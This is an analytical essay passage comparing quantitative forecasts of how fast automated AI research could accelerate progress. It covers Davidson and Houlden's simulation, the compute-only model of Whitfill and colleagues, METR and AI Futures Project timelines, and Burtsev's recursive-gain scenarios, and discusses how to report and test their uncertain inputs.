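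The 57% probability of three years of AI progress in one year depends less on r than the long discussion of it might suggest. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent AI progress, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Their range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of exceeding six, without any later acceleration or slowdown. In the simulation, runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly offset each other. Acceleration matters more for the probability of three years of progress in four months, because that requires software to improve 18 times as fast and the initial speed-up exceeds 18 in only 21% of draws.

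The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. It includes a survey that asked five researchers to imagine 30 AI copies of every researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which corresponds to 10 for software alone. A simple economic model gave 15, and Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be conservative.

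That economic model sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute to 1. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weight, even unlimited AI labour could only double research effort. With the model's λ of 0.6, software would improve about 1.5 times as fast as before, which is below the simulation's range. The simulation therefore excludes a case that the data on σ cannot rule out.

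### The objection and Davidson's reply

In an online discussion of the forecast, a critic objected that the model looked far more rigorous than its inputs justified. The critic's main example was the estimate of how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that AI could learn 3 to 30 times as efficiently as people through fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm, and the critic asked why the number couldn't be 300 or 3 million. Davidson and Houlden's list of possible gains over human learning adds up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They lowered the upper end to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the gains might overlap.

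Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code. The paper is long because it examines each input from several angles, and a reader can easily trace how an input affects the result. He defended the simulation for making the assumptions explicit and letting others substitute their own. But he agreed that his range for the limits was too narrow, and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

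This answers the complaint about complexity well. A forecaster who skipped the simulation would still need opinions about the same quantities, and would find it harder to see what those opinions implied. But the simulation doesn't make its inputs any more certain. The ranges describe what two well-informed people believe, so the 57% is a careful summary of their judgement. Readers who would have chosen a different factor for post-training have no reason to adopt that figure.

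### Two models with the same past

Whitfill and colleagues study how METR's time horizon would grow if compute growth slowed. They model research very differently, with experimental compute as the only input in their Jones equation. Adding AI researchers therefore cannot speed up progress in their model, which, as they point out, rules out a software-only explosion by assumption.

The growth of the time horizon then follows from the growth of compute:

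1. The horizon depends on effective compute, so it grows at 0.454 times the combined growth rate of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.
2. In balanced growth, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows at 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) times that rate.

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. To see how much this might matter, they use OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is longer, at seven years, because AI reaches this harder milestone later and more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown.

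Adding human researchers to the model barely changes this result, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. The shape of the relationship between compute and the horizon matters much more. There are hints in the data that each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by a little less. If this pattern continues, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

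Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. In step 3, these growth rates imply a return to research of about 1.2, the same as Forethought's median. But the return in step 3 applies to compute, while Forethought's applies to AI labour, so the two models give opposite forecasts for a laboratory with automated research and fixed compute.

The next table shows the difference with invented figures. Until year 0, compute and labour each grow 2.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Then compute stops growing and AI takes over all the research. Both models have λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and they fit the earlier history equally well. The entries show the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has grown since year 0.

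| Years after the change | Old trend | Only compute matters | Only AI labour matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.0 | 55 |
| 5 | 243 | 14 | 2,900 |

More data from before year 0 would not help to choose between the models. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of their predictions, that the horizon rises with compute at a constant rate within a family of language models. They found that the Llama and Qwen families roughly fit this prediction, but noted that any other forecasting model with the same constant rate would also fit the data.

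### How much capability full automation requires

Forethought's simulation begins once AI can do all AI research. Forecasting when that will happen also requires an estimate of how much capability or effective compute it takes, which nobody has observed. Davidson's 2023 report and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) both face this problem. In both models, investment buys compute, better algorithms turn it into more effective compute, and effective compute automates tasks. There are data on the earlier steps, but modelers have to extrapolate the last one to levels of automation that don't exist yet.

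Misjudging how much effective compute full automation requires can shift its forecast date by years. Forethought estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, if full automation takes 1,000 times more than a forecaster assumed, it arrives three years later than forecast. If growth has slowed to threefold a year by then, the same error means a delay of more than six years. These figures leave out any help from AI, which would shorten both delays.

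The forecaster also has to assume how gradually automation happens. Suppose the automated share of research tasks follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises. Going from 50% to 99% then takes 2.1 times as many orders of magnitude as going from 10% to 50%. If going from 10% to 50% took a tenfold increase in effective compute, reaching 99% takes a further 120-fold increase, and if it took a 100-fold increase, reaching 99% takes a further 15,000-fold or so. A small error in measuring today's automation can therefore cause a large error in the predicted date of near-complete automation.

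METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports how much such choices affect its forecast. Its model is a simplified version of a larger one by the AI Futures Project. METR tried different values for each parameter while drawing the others at random from their assumed ranges, and recorded the median year of 99% automation. A higher difficulty exponent and slower automation delayed that year the most, while the other parameters had modest effects. According to METR, the two main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can do.

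METR also found that removing equations from the larger model did not change its conclusions much, but both versions still need the same two uncertain inputs.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which is the elasticity of research effort to capability.

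The model's dates also depend on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. One user reported that setting this parameter so that every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute postponed the forecast date for automated coding to 2042. The group's revenue-based forecasts also depend on a guess about how much a company would earn by then.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, varies the recursive gain, which is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of further research. He measures capability on a scale from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He chose the baseline so that AGI arrives in 24 years without this feedback, in line with surveys of experts. Only the recursive gain changes in the table.

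| Recursive gain | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 74 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 25 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The forecast time until AGI varies by a factor of five, and the time between AGI and superintelligence varies by a factor of 160. Two forecasters could therefore roughly agree on when AGI will arrive but disagree greatly about how much time people would then have to prepare for superintelligence.

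Burtsev says that no direct empirical estimates constrain the gain, and he presents his timelines as scenarios, not forecasts. The capability levels he sets as milestones are just as arbitrary. In his case without feedback, superintelligence takes 96 years if the milestone is set at a capability of 0.8, but 56 years if it is set at 0.7 and 216 years if it is set at 0.9.

### Ways to report the uncertainty

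The simplest way to report uncertainty is to give bounds. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the feedback strength is 0.05 with the lowest inputs discussed so far, which are algorithmic progress of 2.5-fold a year and a 1.4-fold productivity gain that applies only to labour. It is 2.4 with the highest, which are tenfold progress and a fourfold gain that came entirely with the last eight ECI points. Bounds don't require anyone to assign probabilities, but a range from 0.05 to 2.4 is little help in judging whether progress is accelerating. It is often more useful to report the value at which the answer changes, such as the sevenfold algorithmic progress calculated above.

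Probability distributions, or priors, give a more specific answer, but that answer can depend heavily on choices the data don't determine. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to three rates of algorithmic progress (3-fold, 6-fold and 10-fold a year) and to three productivity gains (1.4-fold, 2-fold and 4-fold). Only one of the nine combinations gives acceleration, so the probability of acceleration is 11%. If the analyst drops the 1.4-fold gain because few of METR's respondents work on frontier models, the probability rises to 17% without any new measurement.

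The analyst has also treated the inputs as independent, but if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and the ECI rose by 14 points, faster algorithmic progress implies a lower slope. Adjusting the slope to match brings the feedback strength below 1 in all nine combinations, and the probability falls to zero. The upper bound falls from 2.4 to 1.3.

Davidson and Houlden faced a similar choice, and drew p and r independently rather than p and β, which might seem more basic. Since r is p divided by β, a high draw of p with the same r implies a high β. They argue that the best evidence concerns r, the ratio of two growth rates, so a change in p should change β and leave r alone. With β fixed at their median of 0.25, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 would double r from 1.2 to 2.4, even though the growth rates had not changed. Their choice is sensible for this reason, but it doesn't account for links between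 other inputs. For example, a low σ would reduce both the initial speed-up and the return to AI labour.

None of these methods tests whether the model is right. To do that, an analyst can fit the model to earlier data and compare its predictions with later data left out of the fit. Whitfill and colleagues provide a web tool that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons, so someone could enter a company's actual compute since 2025 and see whether the horizon grew as predicted. The test would be most informative if compute growth had changed sharply, because both models in the earlier table would pass if it had stayed steady.

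Forecasts of the acceleration itself can also be scored, but this takes years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study that asked people how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. A tripling would favour the experts' figure by a factor of 2.5, while no tripling would favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.15, which is hardly enough to show who had the better model.
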